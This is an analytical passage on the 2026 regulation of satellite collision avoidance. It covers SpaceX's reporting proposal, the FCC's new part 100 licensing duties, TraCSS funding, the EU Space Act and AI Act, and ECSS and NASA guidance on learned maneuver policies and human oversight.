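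SpaceX says few other operators have to report their maneuvers, and it wants the FCC to require reports from all operators, including foreign-licensed ones that serve US customers. It argues that one-sided reporting could mislead the public about which systems are risky. The wider requirement would also spread a burden that now falls mainly on SpaceX, but the argument is sound.

Even if all operators followed the same reporting rules, they would also need to report their maneuver thresholds for their counts to be comparable. If two fleets faced the same encounters, one that moved when Pc exceeded 1 in 10,000 might report 10 maneuvers, while one that used SpaceX's threshold might report 300. Without the thresholds, the more cautious fleet would look more dangerous.

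### The new US licensing rules

On July 22, 2026, the FCC adopted new satellite licensing rules, part 100, to replace part 25, mainly to speed up licensing. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*, applicants will mostly certify that they comply with technical rules instead of describing how. National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026), published after the vote, still treats part 25 as the current rules, so the new duties may not yet be in force.

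The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) includes several duties related to collision avoidance. The table lists these duties separately from practices the FCC only encourages and ideas it considered but did not adopt.

| Subject | Adopted duty | Encouraged | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact person | Name a collision-avoidance contact and report changes within 10 days | Share the contact with other operators | Report changes within 48 hours |
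| Ephemerides | File them with an approved tracking service | Update every 8 hours in low orbit and every 24 hours above it | Update every second below 4,000 km |
| Safety reports | Report every six months, for satellites outside geostationary orbit | – | NASA's request for more data on high-risk events and ephemeris quality |
| Conjunction warnings | Take "all possible steps" to assess and reduce the risk | Report outages of collision-avoidance systems | – |

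The duty to respond to warnings bears most directly on the decision to manoeuvre. Operators already had to certify that they would respond, and the new rule makes this a direct obligation. It applies to the operator, so using software is no excuse for ignoring a warning. The rule's phrase "all possible steps" can't sensibly mean a burn after every message, so a learned policy that waits for better tracking may well comply, provided the operator can show that waiting is part of sound risk management.

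Operators must also follow the debris plans they submit and tell the FCC within 30 days if a plan changes significantly. Replacing a fixed rule with a learned policy might count as a significant change if the plan described how the satellite avoids collisions. The FCC's explanation of the duty doesn't settle whether this replacement, or retraining a policy, would count.

### Objections to the new duties

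Satellite operators and their trade group told the FCC that 48 hours was too short to report a new contact, since the deadline could fall on a weekend or holiday. The FCC kept the existing 10 days. The longer deadline is convenient for operators, but a conjunction can appear and pass within a week, so the listed contact could be out of date throughout. SpaceX's paging failure before the Aeolus maneuver also happened over a holiday weekend.

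Capella Space and a small-satellite trade group argued that safety reports would largely repeat what operators already share in their ephemerides. The FCC replied that an ephemeris may not show which maneuvers were responses to conjunctions or which satellites an operator had retired. NASA wanted more detail in the reports but conceded that this would significantly increase the amount of information collected. The FCC declined to require the extra detail for now and asked for further comments.

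Other parts of the industry welcomed the lighter process, which the Commercial Space Federation praised for "reducing regulatory burdens" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Jewett (2026) reports in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* that the FCC continued in this direction with a September 30 decision exempting space activities from certain federal environmental rules. But the FCC's existing debris rules stay in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Set to Consider Rewrite of Satellite Licensing Rules* (2026).

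There is a reasonable case for certifications. A long description of a neural network takes time to read and would not prove that the network is safe, and reports of results may be more useful. But results reveal rare failures slowly, and the first failure might be a collision.

The FCC says the reports cover conjunctions, satellite reliability and re-entries. Operators could make them much more informative about automation, without exposing trade secrets, by adding their maneuver threshold, whether a learned policy chooses burns, how many burns people canceled, and the dates of major software changes. A small operator could provide these in a few lines.

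### Traffic coordination and mission certificates

TraCSS, the US government's traffic coordination system, was still in its pilot phase in late August (Jewett, 2026, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*). The Office of Space Commerce, which runs it, received $52.5 million for 2026, but the administration asked for only $11 million for 2027, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. The office's director told Congress that work on TraCSS could continue on the smaller budget. The office is considering fees and a system owned by a contractor.

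TraCSS gives operators data and warnings. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it can order a satellite to move or that it can inspect the software that decides whether to move. It could still help supervise automated satellites by providing a record of the warnings an operator received, independent of the operator's own logs. Fees would make it less useful for supervision if they led small operators to leave.

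The same office is also testing a certificate for new kinds of space missions that don't fit existing rules. National Law Review's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program for Novel In-Space* (2026) describes the pilot as voluntary and non-binding, and Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) adds that the certificate has no direct legal effect. A group of satellites that inspects other spacecraft autonomously might qualify, but an internet satellite with a learned avoidance policy probably wouldn't, since the FCC already licenses such satellites.

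### The proposed EU Space Act and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025, with rules that would start to apply in 2030. As a proposal, it creates no duties for operators. The act would set common requirements for space safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact, and would require operators to use a collision-avoidance warning service. These requirements are not specific to machine learning, so they would apply whether a satellite avoids collisions automatically or waits for an engineer.

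It would also cover foreign operators that sell services in the EU, including SpaceX. SpaceX similarly asks the FCC to require reports from foreign-licensed operators that serve Americans. Such rules can prevent companies from choosing the most lenient country for their licence, but an operator with customers in many countries may have to follow several sets of rules for one satellite.

A learned policy would probably meet the broad definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The act's strictest duties, such as logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses does not mention spacecraft, but it includes safety components of "critical digital infrastructure", which covers public communications networks. The EU's list of critical sectors has a separate entry for space, but the AI Act did not adopt that entry.

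A learned avoidance policy on a European internet constellation might therefore count as high-risk, because it arguably protects a communications network. That argument is much weaker for an imaging satellite. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes or for scientific research, so it probably would not cover an experiment like InnoCube's. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

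### Handbooks

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes technical standards for European space projects, has published a handbook with guidance on developing machine-learning software and verifying that it works. The safety cage flown on InnoCube takes its design from this handbook.

The handbook is not binding by itself. ECSS handbooks only give guidance, while ECSS standards contain requirements that a customer such as ESA can write into a contract. A company that builds satellites with its own money could ignore both unless its licence or a customer required them. One argument for keeping the advice voluntary is that learned controllers have flown only a handful of times, so a detailed rule could lock in methods that soon prove inferior. But the basic precautions, such as an independent way to switch off the policy, are unlikely to become obsolete.

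NASA's handbook on conjunctions is more specific about maneuvers, with its 1-in-10,000 threshold, up to 16 hours' notice and an abort command. NASA can require its own missions to follow such practices. They are advice for other operators, although other agencies make some of them binding. For example, NASA and others asked the FCC to require a collision-avoidance contact, and it did. Starlink's authorization also requires SpaceX to work with NASA so that Starlink satellites do not unduly constrain NASA's missions.

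Under Starlink's published procedure, satellites in their working orbits usually fire their thrusters within about five hours of settling a manoeuvre plan, far less than the 16 hours that are advised but not required.

A strict 16-hour notice rule could cause harm, though. In the October 2025 encounter, the other satellite maneuvered only four and a half hours before the pass, so a Starlink satellite that had to give 16 hours' notice could not legally have moved out of the way. A better rule would require early notice when there is time, and allow a late burn in an emergency if the operator announces it immediately and keeps records that explain it.
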